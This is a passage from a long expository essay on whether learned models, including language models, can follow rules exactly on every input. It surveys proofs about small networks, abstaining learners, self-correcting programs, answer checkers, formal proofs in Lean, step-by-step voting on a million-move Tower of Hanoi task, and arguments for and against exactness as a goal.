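This must hold at every step of every run. After the extra training, the largest probability in each case was above 1 − 1.2 × 10^−7 for the arithmetic controllers. Even so, if every step shifted a fraction 1.2 × 10^−7 of the right state's weight to wrong states and none returned, only about 0.25% would remain on the right state after 50 million steps. The experiments give no sign of this, but a proof would have to exclude it for runs of any length.

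Anyone who needs correct sums can avoid the problem by using the extracted machine instead of the network, in which case gradient descent was a way to search for an ordinary program.

### Resetting the network's memory

An earlier method avoids the drift in memory altogether. It builds on Reed and de Freitas's *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (2015), in which a recurrent network learns to call small subprograms, such as one that adds a single column of digits, by training on traces that include these calls. Whenever one subprogram calls another, the network's memory resets to zero, and its earlier contents return when the call ends.

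*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) changed only the traces. In the original version, the addition program loops over the columns, so its memory can pick up irrelevant information, such as the number of columns so far. In the new version, the program adds one column, moves left, and calls itself to add the rest. The memory resets at each column, so the network's computation there cannot depend on how many columns came before.

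This leaves few cases to check. Two decimal digits and a carry of 0 or 1 give 200 combinations, plus the cases at the end of a number. If the network handles each of these correctly, it adds numbers of any length correctly, again by induction. Cai and colleagues made these checks for addition and several sorting tasks. Since the network always behaves the same way when it starts from the same memory and is given the same symbols, the proof applies to the network itself and needs no assumption about drift.

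But Cai and colleagues' network needs more information in its traces. They include which subprogram to call and when to return, whereas the traces for Papazov and colleagues' learner show only what happens on the grid. The subprogram calls already divide the problem into small pieces, which is much of the work of designing the algorithm.

### Proofs about small transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary one-layer transformers, not designed to be easy to verify, and then tried to prove how well they worked. The task was to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can check them all. The 151 transformers had an average accuracy of 99.92%, or an average of about 13,000 wrong answers per transformer.

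Gross and colleagues looked for proofs that take less computation than checking every input. They found that the transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. The copying is less reliable for numbers below 7, so a transformer may fail on the roughly one in 7,000 inputs whose four numbers are all below 7.

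With this explanation, a proof can check the attention and the copying separately. It then has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. For other inputs, it assumes the worst case for how the numbers combine. The table gives averages over the 151 transformers.

| Method of proof | Proved accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
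| Check attention and copying separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Rely more heavily on the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second method takes about four million times less computation than the first, but it cannot exclude errors on nearly 5% of inputs. A proof of exactness would need a bound above 1 − 1/16,777,216, since a single wrong answer lowers the accuracy by 1/16,777,216. Small irregularities in the weights make this difficult. They have little effect in practice, but without an explanation of them, a proof has to assume that they combine in the most harmful way, and larger networks have more of them.

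*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations of how networks work, since a more faithful explanation leads to a tighter bound. That may be a more realistic use than certifying exactness, at least for networks that were not designed to be verified.

### Who supplied the algorithm

The transformers in Gross and colleagues' study had to learn their own method and did not become exact. In the studies that achieved exactness, the researchers already had an algorithm and supplied its steps. Back de Luca and colleagues listed every template, Papazov and colleagues wrote an expert program for each task, and Cai and colleagues also divided the work into subprograms.

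Silva (2026), in *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution*, trained a network on complete records of a simulated processor. The network learned to choose operations and where to store their results, while fixed, built-in units performed the arithmetic. The system matched the correct execution exactly on the main benchmark, but this does not prove that it would do so on every program.

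A developer who has a program that generates arithmetic traces could run that program instead of training a network, so the results matter more for the debate about what networks can learn. György and colleagues attribute the failures of current systems to how developers train them, not to neural networks themselves, and the extracted machines are good evidence that gradient descent can arrive at an exact rule.

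Training on visible actions might also be useful when people can demonstrate a procedure but have never written it down, as with a clerk who has processed one type of claim for twenty years. The experiments so far don't cover this case. Their traces contain no mistakes, and every relevant action takes place on the grid, whereas a clerk may misread a form or rely on a phone call that nobody recorded. There would also be no expert program to compare an extracted machine with, so the same kind of proof would not be possible. People could instead inspect the machine's states and transitions, or prove that it satisfies a written policy if there is one.

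Some systems have learned exact or nearly exact procedures from less guidance. Papazov and colleagues cite Pierrot and colleagues (2019), whose agents learned by reinforcement from a hierarchy of subprograms, each with conditions it must satisfy. If such an agent passes certain checks, it provably solves the Tower of Hanoi with any number of disks. Payani and Fekri (2019) recovered recursive programs from true and false statements about the programs' outputs, without traces, but they supplied addition as a building block for multiplication and did not prove that the programs work on all inputs. Gold's theorem shows that no method can learn every computable function from inputs and outputs alone, but a method may still be able to learn addition.

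## Ways to guarantee single answers from an imperfect model

Researchers have proved that a few small networks follow a rule on every input, but nobody has done this for a large language model. However, a customer who asks the price of sending one parcel needs only that price to be right, and a system can sometimes guarantee this even if its model makes mistakes. The system can decline some questions, combine the model's answers to several random inputs, check each answer before passing it on, or split a task into small steps and hold a vote on each. All of these methods have drawbacks, and each still depends on some average.

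### Declining to answer

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988), Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan studied learners that may answer "I don't know" but must never be wrong. A simple learner of this kind keeps every function in its hypothesis class that fits the examples so far. Given a new input, it returns an output only if all of these functions agree on it, and otherwise answers "I don't know." As long as the class contains the rule and the examples are labeled correctly, the rule is among the remaining functions, so any output they all agree on must be right.

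Suppose the class contains only two comparisons of 32-bit numbers, "larger than" and "at least as large", and none of the million random pairs in the training data is equal. Both comparisons fit the data, and they disagree only on equal pairs, so the learner answers correctly on every unequal pair and declines all 4.3 billion equal ones. A shop that used it would have to ask an employee about a gift card whose balance matched the price, but it would not reject the card. Once the learner is given the employee's answer, only "at least as large" still fits, and the learner never declines again.

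How often the learner declines depends on the inputs it receives. For example, a learner may know that a shop delivers free above some threshold, and have seen it charge for delivery on a $300 order and deliver a $700 order free. It can then answer for orders up to $300 and from $700 upwards, but must decline those in between. After n random orders, the next one falls in this gap only if it is closer to the threshold than every earlier order on the same side. Among n + 1 orders from the same distribution, at most two can be the closest on their side, and the newest is no more likely than any other to be one of them. The learner therefore declines with probability at most 2/(n + 1), or 1% after 199 orders. If a promotion then brings in many orders close to the threshold, the learner may decline most of them, but it still gives no wrong answers.

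*On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification* (Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, 2010) analyzes the trade-off between answering often and answering correctly. A learner that answers only when all the functions that fit its training examples agree will answer at least as often as any other learner that is never wrong. If it also answered when two of those functions disagreed, it would be wrong whenever the rule was the function it didn't follow.

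For a class H with finitely many functions, a short calculation limits how often the learner declines. Let p_h be the probability that a wrong function h disagrees with the rule f* on a random input. This function still fits after n examples with probability (1 − p_h)^n. It makes the learner decline only if it still fits and the next input lies in its disagreement region, so

$$\Pr[\text{decline}]\ \le\ \sum_{h\ne f^*}p_h(1-p_h)^n\ \le\ \frac{|H|-1}{e\,n}$$

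because p(1 − p)^n is never larger than 1/(en). The bound grows with the size of the class, whereas the number of examples that PAC learning needs grows only with its logarithm.

With some large classes, the learner hardly ever answers. If the alarm with a hundred sensors never sounds and the class contains all linear classifiers, then for every reading the learner has not seen, some linear classifier outputs 1 on that reading alone and still fits the data. The learner must therefore decline every new reading, even though always answering 0 would be right every time. With the same class, the learner must also decline every equal pair it has not seen when learning the comparison rule, no matter how many other equal pairs it has seen.

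A large neural network can represent many more functions than a linear classifier, so a network that followed this method strictly would be useless. Developers can instead train several networks and have the system decline to answer when their outputs differ, or have a single network decline when it gives its answer a low probability. Neither approach guarantees that an answer is correct, because ten networks trained on uniformly random pairs could all learn "strictly larger" and give the same wrong answer on (5, 5) with high probability.

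Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, count how often a learner declines to answer when an opponent chooses the inputs. Each time it declines, the learner is given the correct output, which eliminates at least one function, so it declines at most |H| − 1 times. In the delivery example, with 1,024 possible thresholds, an opponent can present orders of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each order may eliminate only one threshold, so the learner can decline 1,023 times. A learner that always answers by majority vote makes at most ten mistakes.

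In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai and colleagues let the test inputs come from any source, but the learner receives the whole batch, without labels, before it answers. It first picks a function that fits the training data. It then looks for another that fits the training data but gives different outputs on many of the test inputs, and it declines to answer wherever the two disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs until it finds no such function.

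Suppose the learner has trained on random pairs and picked the rule "strictly larger". If half of the pairs in a test batch are equal, its search finds "at least as large", which disagrees with its rule on the equal pairs, so it declines them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for classes of limited complexity, such a learner makes few mistakes on the test batch and rarely declines inputs from the training distribution. However, this guarantee still covers only average performance. If the batch contains a single equal pair among a million others, the learner may answer it wrongly, because it searches only for functions that disagree with its rule on many inputs.

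### Correcting an answer with random inputs

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1993) how to get a reliable answer on any input from a program that is right on most of them. The rule must have a suitable structure. Take the rule that multiplies a number by 7 and keeps the last 32 binary digits. It is linear, which means that f\*(x + r) = f\*(x) + f\*(r), provided that every sum also keeps only its last 32 digits. Suppose a program P is wrong on 1% of the 2^32 inputs, and a user wants the correct output for x:

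1. Choose r at random, with the same probability for each of the 2^32 numbers.
2. Run the program on x + r and on r.
3. Compute P(x + r) − P(r). If both outputs are right, the result is f\*(x).

Whatever x is, x + r is equally likely to be any of the 2^32 numbers, so the program is wrong on it with probability 1%. It is also wrong on r with probability 1%. A trial therefore fails at most 2% of the time. If the user runs 11 independent trials and takes the majority answer, the result can be wrong only if at least six trials fail, which has a probability of at most

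$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}(0.02)^k(0.98)^{11-k}\approx 2.7\times 10^{-8}$$

or about 3 in 100 million. This takes 22 runs of the program instead of one.

The bound holds for every x because the randomness comes from r. Even if the program were wrong on every number below 42 million, and those were the only numbers anyone used, the corrected answers would be as reliable there as elsewhere.

A developer can even make the program exact, with high probability, by picking 23 random values of r once and using them for every input. The majority answer for a given x is then wrong with probability below 2 × 10^−13, so the chance that the corrected program is wrong on any of the 4.3 billion inputs is less than 0.1%.

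The developer also needs to know that the error rate is low. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld test this without a list of correct answers, by checking on random pairs whether P(x + y) equals P(x) + P(y). A program that passes almost every time agrees with some linear function on almost all inputs. That function could be the wrong one, since a program that multiplied by 9 would also pass. The developer therefore has to confirm one value as well, such as the corrected output for 1. *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof* (2014) develops a test of this kind for the integers, which have no uniform distribution.

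Several other rules have the structure that this method needs:

- *Parity.* Flip a random set of digits, and compare the parity of the result with the parity of the set.
- *Multiplication modulo N.* The product ab equals (a + r)(b + s) − r(b + s) − (a + r)s + rs, and each of these four products has two uniformly random factors. A program that is wrong on 1% of pairs fails at most 4% of trials.
- *Polynomials of degree 2 modulo a prime above 3.* Here f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r), so three calls are enough.
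- *Discrete logarithms.* The task is to find the exponent that turns one number into another, modulo a prime.

To find the discrete logarithm of 9 to base 2 modulo 11, for instance, a user can pick the random exponent 5 and multiply 9 by 2^5, which leaves a remainder of 2. The program then only has to find the discrete logarithm of 2, which is 1. Subtracting 5 from 1 gives −4, which is equivalent to 6 because the powers of 2 repeat every ten steps, and 2^6 = 64 leaves a remainder of 9. As *Towards P≠NP from Extended Frege lower bounds* (2023) explains, this randomization turns a program that solves a fraction p of inputs into one that solves each input with probability at least p. The user can check each answer by computing the power, so even p = 1% is enough to find the right exponent in an average of at most 100 attempts.

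The comparison rule has no obvious reduction of this kind. Adding the same random number to a and b preserves their order, as long as neither sum is too long. But it also turns an equal pair into another equal pair, on which the strict comparison is wrong again. Adding different random numbers to a and b makes a tie unlikely, but then the order of the sums is weak evidence of the order of a and b.

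A user who knows that the program may fail on ties can compare 2a + 1 with 2b instead. The first is odd and the second is even, so they are never equal, and 2a + 1 is larger exactly when a is at least as large as b. This takes one more binary digit and fixes only the error the user already knows about.

Splitting a problem can also help with a language model. In Sato's test, GPT-5.2 got 127 × 82 wrong but every product of numbers up to 126 right. A user could have asked for 60 × 82 and 67 × 82, then added 4,920 and 5,494 to get the correct answer, 10,414. This split works because Sato had checked every product in that range. Random splits depend instead on the model's error rate on random numbers, which may be much higher than its error rate on the small numbers people usually ask about. Once a program is wrong on 25% of random inputs, a trial that calls it twice may fail half the time, and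 a majority vote over trials no longer guarantees anything.

### Checking each answer

A *checker* is a program that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. If it never accepts a wrong answer, and the system returns only accepted answers, then whenever the model makes a mistake, the system returns no answer.

Suppose a model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, along with the equation 6 = 3 · 30 − 84. A checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides 3 · 30 − 84, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The checker does not have to search for the divisor or use any information about the model.

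Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, turn this idea into a general definition. The model gives an answer to an input, and the checker then asks it questions over several rounds before accepting or rejecting the answer. Three properties matter:

- *Completeness*: some prover can always convince the checker of the correct answer.
- *Soundness*: for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can make the checker accept with probability above a small number s, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows how the checker works.
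- *Verifiability*: on a random input from a distribution D, the model gives an answer and convinces the checker of it with probability at least β.

Completeness and soundness are properties of the hand-written checker and hold for every input, while verifiability is a property of the trained model and is an average over D. The model is right on at least a share β − s of inputs from D. More usefully, on any input from any source, the chance that a user ends up with a wrong answer after one attempt is at most s.

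A user who keeps asking until the checker accepts needs a very small s, the maximum chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer. If s is 1% and the model is always wrong on some input, the chance that a wrong answer is accepted within a hundred attempts can be as high as 63%. Repeating the check reduces s. For example, Rūsiņš Freivalds's check for a claimed matrix product C = AB picks a random list v of 0s and 1s and tests whether A(Bv) equals Cv. A wrong product passes with probability at most ½, so its chance of passing 20 independent checks is less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the 20 checks take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product by the school method takes a billion.

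Amit and colleagues propose two ways to train a model for this. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates records of conversations that ended with the checker accepting. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model produces its own conversations and learns only from those the checker accepts, so it must already succeed sometimes. They prove that transcript learning works under simplifying assumptions that neural networks may not satisfy.

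As a test, Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers. According to the summary site PaperNotes, in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a version of transcript learning with extra annotations reached 96% verifiability, which leaves the user without a proven answer on the other 4% of inputs.

A checker is useful only if checking an answer takes less work than solving the problem. For the comparison rule, a program that could check the answer could compare the numbers itself. Soundness also assumes that the checker performs every check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most research on verifying model outputs either uses verification for training or makes this assumption, which is doubtful when the checker is a person.

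A short program can also check an answer, for example by confirming that a travel plan stays within budget and that each flight leaves after the previous one lands. If the model's answer is a program, running it on a few test cases is a much weaker check, because it covers only those cases. A program that compares numbers might pass tests that contain no ties and still fail on ties.

*Proof assistants*, such as Lean, cover a far wider range of problems. They are programs that check every step of a proof in a formal language. György and colleagues acknowledge that learning works well in systems that search for formal proofs or choose moves in a game. They note that when the input is already in symbolic form, a failure of the learned part may slow the system but does not make its answers incorrect.

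### Translating the question

Most questions are not in symbolic form, so they have to be translated first. If a customer writes that she is sending two boxes of 3 kg each and the model extracts a total weight of 3 kg, a program that applies the tariff perfectly will still return the price for 3 kg instead of 6 kg.

Similar mistakes occur in mathematics. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. The statement "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is true for ordinary whole numbers but false in a translation that uses Lean's natural numbers. A translation can also contain a condition that nothing satisfies, such as requiring a natural number to be less than zero. Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion, because the conclusion has no case in which it could fail.

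György and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Lin and colleagues that correctly translated 76% of problems into formal statements when they resembled its training data and 46% when they did not. At the lower rate, about 540 of 1,000 formal statements would differ in meaning from the original problems. The system may fail to prove many of these, since a mistranslated statement is often false, but any proof it does find will pass the check.

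Models have since become much better at writing formal proofs, as OpenAI showed in August 2026 when it released solutions to ten open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's statement that the model itself formalized each argument in Lean, so a learned model also did the translation. OpenAI adds in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped with the formalization and take responsibility for the correctness of the proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the files do not contain "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in Lean.

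On October 6, OpenAI released a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. It had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company published only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so these numbers do not give a success rate.

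Only about 42% of the main results have formal proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI says that some of the unformalized results could contain issues, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports. Within a day, the company had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science. Lean would reject a proof with a sign error in one of its steps, but a human reader can easily miss the error.

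The 42% cannot be compared with the 2025 system's translation rates, because it measures how many results have a formal version, while those rates measure how often a formal statement had the intended meaning. A mathematician must still confirm that the statement and definitions in a Lean proof express the claimed theorem, but this is usually much less work than checking the whole argument. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of proofs in ordinary prose is hard to establish without expert review. A shop can divide the work in the same way by asking the customer to confirm the weight and destination that the model extracted, and only then calculating the price.

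### Voting on small steps

Mistakes add up over a long task, so *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used voting to choose every move in a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which needed 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system ran a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, several times. Each run received only the previous move, the current position and a strategy, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system accepted the first answer to get three more votes than any other.

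If only two answers compete and each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, the effect of requiring a lead of k votes is easy to calculate. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap right and wrong votes throughout. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The winner always has exactly k more votes, so the swap multiplies the probability by ((1 − p)/p)^k. The chance that the right answer wins one step, and the chance that it wins all s steps, are therefore

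$$P_{\text{step}}=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}},\qquad P_{\text{all}}=P_{\text{step}}^{\,s}$$

The model's error rate was around one in 1,000 for most of its answers. At exactly that rate, the chance of getting every move right with a single vote per step would be less than one in 10^455. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises this to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The table shows what it takes to reach 95% at other levels of accuracy.

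| Accuracy of one vote | Lead required | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the length of the task slightly more than doubles the computation. The expected computation rises exponentially with the number of moves per run, because a run with more moves is less likely to get all of them right.

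The system solved the puzzle without a mistake. A single success is weak evidence of its reliability, since it rules out only success rates below 5% with 95% confidence. The votes on individual steps are more informative. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially with each round of voting after the third, as the formula predicts.

The calculation assumes that at every step the right answer is more likely than any other. When a wrong answer is more likely, requiring a larger lead makes the outcome worse. For example, if each vote is right only 40% of the time and a single wrong answer gets the rest, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time. A model that has learned "strictly larger" is an extreme case, because every vote on (5, 5) is for the same wrong answer.

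Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's method also takes a majority, but each trial uses new random inputs, so the trials fail independently. Asking a language model the same question again relies on the randomness in how it chooses tokens, which does not guarantee that its errors are independent.

The researchers had some evidence that mistakes were close to independent. When they ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong in both runs. But in the full task, more steps than expected began with two wrong votes unless the system discarded answers that were badly formatted or very long. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, often because the model had kept going over the same reasoning, so the final system rejected any answer over 750 tokens.

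Even with this filter, one step took 18 votes. In two of the wrong answers, the model misread which end of a list was the top of a peg and tried to put disk 13 on disk 14, although disk 2 was on top. The two answers placed disk 13 at opposite ends of the list, so they counted as votes for different answers. The researchers suggest rewording the prompt between votes to make shared mistakes less likely.

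The system also relied on people to divide the task and supply a strategy in the prompt, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the researchers instead had copies of the same model propose how to split each problem, and other copies vote on the proposals and the results. With enough votes, this system solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

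## Arguments over whether AI systems should be held to exactness

György and colleagues want researchers to aim for correctness on every well-formed input, not just a good average. They discuss several objections in their paper. Other objections come from people writing about related questions, such as whether AI has already reached human-level intelligence.

### Whether current methods will get there

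Developers keep finding inputs on which their models fail and adding similar ones to the training data. György and colleagues accept that this might eventually lead to exact learning, "effectively by hill-climbing to a teaching set". But it might only remove the embarrassing mistakes, until models seem logical for most practical purposes.

The outcome depends on how much each added example repairs. Suppose a model has learned "strictly larger" instead of "at least as large", and its developers add the pair (5, 5) to the training data. If the model switches to the right rule, that one example fixes all 4.3 billion equal pairs of 32-bit numbers. If it only memorizes the answer for (5, 5), fixing the rest would take almost 12 years, even at a million repairs a day.

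*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) works out when a finite set of examples is enough. It distinguishes two kinds of information a learner might use at each step. A *coordinate*, such as a position or a count, takes new values as inputs get longer. A *coincidence* is whether two things match, which has the same two possible answers at any length.

If a learner's answers depend on a coordinate, some other learner behaves identically on all the training inputs but differently on a longer one. A learner that uses only coincidences, the current symbol, and a finite set of states and records can encounter only finitely many situations. For such learners, He and Wu prove that there is an input size such that any learner that is right on all inputs up to that size is right on every input its memory can hold.

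Reversing a string illustrates the difference. A learner that stores each symbol under its position has no rule for position 41 if its training strings had at most 40 symbols. Another learner could raise a counter by one for each symbol it reads, lower it by one for each symbol it outputs, and look up the symbol it read when the counter last had its current value. This learner uses only whether two counter values match, so it encounters just eight situations, all of which occur in strings of at most two symbols.

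He and Wu trained a machine of this kind on strings of at most five symbols. After they enlarged its counters, it reversed a string of a million symbols without error. A transformer reversed strings of 40 symbols perfectly but did no better than chance on strings of 50. But He and Wu designed the machine's memory themselves and trained only its controller, so the result does not show that a language model would learn from so few examples.

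*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) is more optimistic about language models. It argues that they learn to reason step by step when the next token depends on only a small amount of the preceding text, and that this lets them solve problems longer than those in training. Written column addition seems to meet this condition, since each step needs only two digits and a carry. But the model still has to find those digits in a long text, which may make it depend on positions again.

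György and colleagues doubt that repairs are enough, because people keep finding new failures of the same kind. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) object to this style of argument in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, criticizing hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" and always predict failure just beyond what AI has achieved. Skeptics could avoid this criticism by saying in advance what would change their minds. For example, after developers repair a failure, skeptics could write new problems of the same kind and measure how often the model still gets them wrong.

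The evidence as of 2026 favors the more modest version of the optimists' claim, that current methods may make mistakes rare enough for many uses without ever reaching exactness. Models have proved open mathematical problems, and many of the recorded elementary failures came from models that developers have since replaced. But nobody has shown that a large language model follows even the rule for addition on every input.

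György and colleagues also argue that naming the goal would speed up progress even if developers kept to gradual methods. They compare this to a change of goal in statistical research on data with rare extreme values. The usual estimate of an average is the mean of n measurements. If the estimate may miss by more than some margin only once in a million times, the mean can require a margin of up to 1,000σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation. A statistician aiming for this reliability can instead split the measurements into about 110 groups and take the median of the group means, which requires a margin of only about 21σ/√n. This shows that a new goal can lead to better methods, but not that it will do so for reasoning.

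### Whether people meet the standard

People make mistakes in arithmetic and are still generally intelligent. This is a problem for the claim, in the full title of György and colleagues' paper, that exact learning is essential for general intelligence. Chen and colleagues try to separate what intelligence requires from what humans merely happen to have. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they answer the complaint that language models present false information by saying that people also have false memories and cognitive biases.

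A slip is different from a wrong rule, though. Someone who multiplies 127 by 82 incorrectly can usually state the method, repeat the calculation on paper and find the mistake. A program that has learned "strictly larger" when the correct rule is "at least as large" gives the same wrong answer on (5, 5) every time it runs.

He and Wu discuss an operation called *quus*, which the philosopher Saul Kripke invented. Quus gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. A child who has added only numbers below 57 has seen nothing that rules out quus, but she goes on to add larger numbers correctly. She might sometimes forget a carry, but when someone points it out, she corrects the sum and keeps the same rule.

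A person can also use paper to make up for the limits of her memory. When Alan Turing analyzed computation in the 1930s, he had in mind a person who calculates with pencil and paper, has finitely many states of mind, and looks at only a few squares of the paper at a time. Such a person can handle numbers of any length.

Language models can also state rules and write out their steps, so a person working on paper should be compared with a model that is allowed to write out its steps.

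People and AI systems still differ in how well one ability predicts another. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) points out that a good bar exam score is a reasonable sign that a student will become a competent lawyer, but a weaker sign of an AI system's competence. A model may prove a theorem and then misjudge a string of 11 brackets. Companies design their checks around mistakes people usually make, so they may miss one that no employee would make.

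Human performance also does not determine what we should expect from a machine. For example, a shop would return a calculator that made as many arithmetic mistakes as the shop's staff.

### Systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument against neural networks began with the observation that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this *systematicity* and explained it by proposing that the mind combines symbols according to rules, so the same parts can be rearranged. They argued that a network could learn to handle one of the sentences without the other, and that if it handled both, its basic design would not explain why.

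Critics of connectionism, the study of the mind through neural networks, complain that it "treats learning as basically a sort of statistical modeling". Rothschild (2026), who quotes this complaint in *The New Associationism*, thinks the success of deep learning has weakened their case. Language models, image generators and game-playing systems all rely on supervised learning, in which a system compares its outputs with targets and gradually reduces the difference. Since the same mechanism works for such different tasks, he concludes that it is not too limited to account for human abilities. He adds that the successes also depend on network designs far beyond anything earlier theorists imagined.

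Rothschild leaves open how systematic these networks are. His evidence is about how much they can do, but a network can do a great deal and still fail on some rearrangements of familiar parts.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested systematicity more directly in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a transformer on many small invented languages, so that it had to infer the meanings of new words from a few examples. It then interpreted new combinations of the words about as well as people did. People gave the answer the rules required only about 80% of the time, so a network can match human systematicity without being exact.

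Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could implement a system of symbols and rules, but they would then attribute its systematicity to the symbols. They could say this about the controllers of Papazov and colleagues, who have the same aim as György and colleagues and extracted symbolic machines from trained networks. György and colleagues take no position in the philosophical debate, and for their purposes it is enough that the system follows the rule.

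### Questions with several right answers

Exactness is harder to define for questions in ordinary language. György and colleagues' general definition assumes a probability distribution over the correct answers to each question. In their example, the loss is 1 if the model's answer differs in meaning from an answer drawn from this distribution, and 0 otherwise. A difference in wording alone, such as "$12" instead of "twelve dollars", therefore adds no loss.

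It does not work for questions with several different correct answers. Suppose a user asks for a prime number below 10, and the distribution gives 2, 3, 5 and 7 a probability of ¼ each. A model that always answers 3 is always right, but its loss on this question is ¾. No model can do better, so the exact loss can never fall below ¾. A small change solves this. If A(x) is the set of acceptable answers to question x, the exact loss can be defined as

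$$L^*(h)=\sup_x\ \mathbf{1}[\,h(x)\notin A(x)\,]$$

This is zero precisely when the model gives an acceptable answer to every question.

Someone still has to decide what belongs in A(x). If a customer asks what it costs to send "two boxes, 3 kg", the boxes could weigh 3 kg each or 3 kg in total. A developer could accept either price, require the model to ask which weight is meant, or exclude the question as not well-formed. But a developer who can exclude questions after seeing the model's answers can make any model count as exact by excluding every question it got wrong.

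*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes that a claim of reliability must come with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions under which the system will operate, and documented evidence. For a claim of exactness, this means the developer should fix both the range of questions and the acceptable answers before testing.

György and colleagues suggest removing ambiguity by telling the model to answer in a particular format. This makes the answer clearer but does not clarify the question, which may depend on unstated premises. In one of their own examples, they want a system to infer "my house has windows" from "all buildings have windows", although nobody has said that a house is a building. They admit that it is hard to determine when a system may add such a premise.

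Experts disagree about which everyday arguments are deductive. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls the distinction between deductive and other arguments fragile, and notes that some theorists consider all reasoning in natural language to be deductive. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) describes correctness as a social construct and recommends judging software by how confident we are that it is fit for its purpose.

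Although some cases are unclear, others have one correct answer. Once the customer confirms that the boxes weigh 6 kg in total, the tariff determines the price. A model should also give the same answer to two questions that mean the same thing, and a tester can check this without knowing the right answer. A model fails this check if it multiplies two numbers correctly when the question is worded one way and incorrectly when it is worded another way.

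### Being exact and proving it

György and colleagues concede that exactness is very hard to verify but regard this as a separate problem. Whether a network follows the rule on every input does not depend on whether anyone can prove it. The neural controllers of Papazov and colleagues may be exact, although the proofs for them depend on assumptions. No general method can calculate how long test inputs must be to establish whether a network is exact.

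Exactness can be a useful goal even if nobody can confirm that a network has reached it. A single counterexample proves that a network is not exact, and developers can learn from it. György and colleagues also suggest designing networks that are easier to certify, as researchers have done to protect image classifiers against small malicious changes.

*Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) sets a stricter standard, at least for machines that learn probabilities. It requires a machine to have assurance that its estimates converge to the truth, and does not accept a probability of convergence below 1. Gold's learner would fail this kind of requirement because it cannot determine whether its current guess is final. This seems too strict for a research goal, but someone who relies on a system to control a dangerous machine needs evidence that the system is right.

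Some tasks create a deeper problem. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) argues that there is a fundamental tension between being accurate, being trusted and matching human reasoning, on tasks that include checking programs. A short example shows how such a tension can arise. Suppose a program asks an AI system whether the program will ever print "error", and prints it only if the system answers "no":

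1. If the system answers "no", the program prints "error", so the answer is wrong.
2. If the system answers "yes", the program prints nothing, so the answer is wrong again.
3. A system that never gives a wrong answer therefore cannot answer at all.

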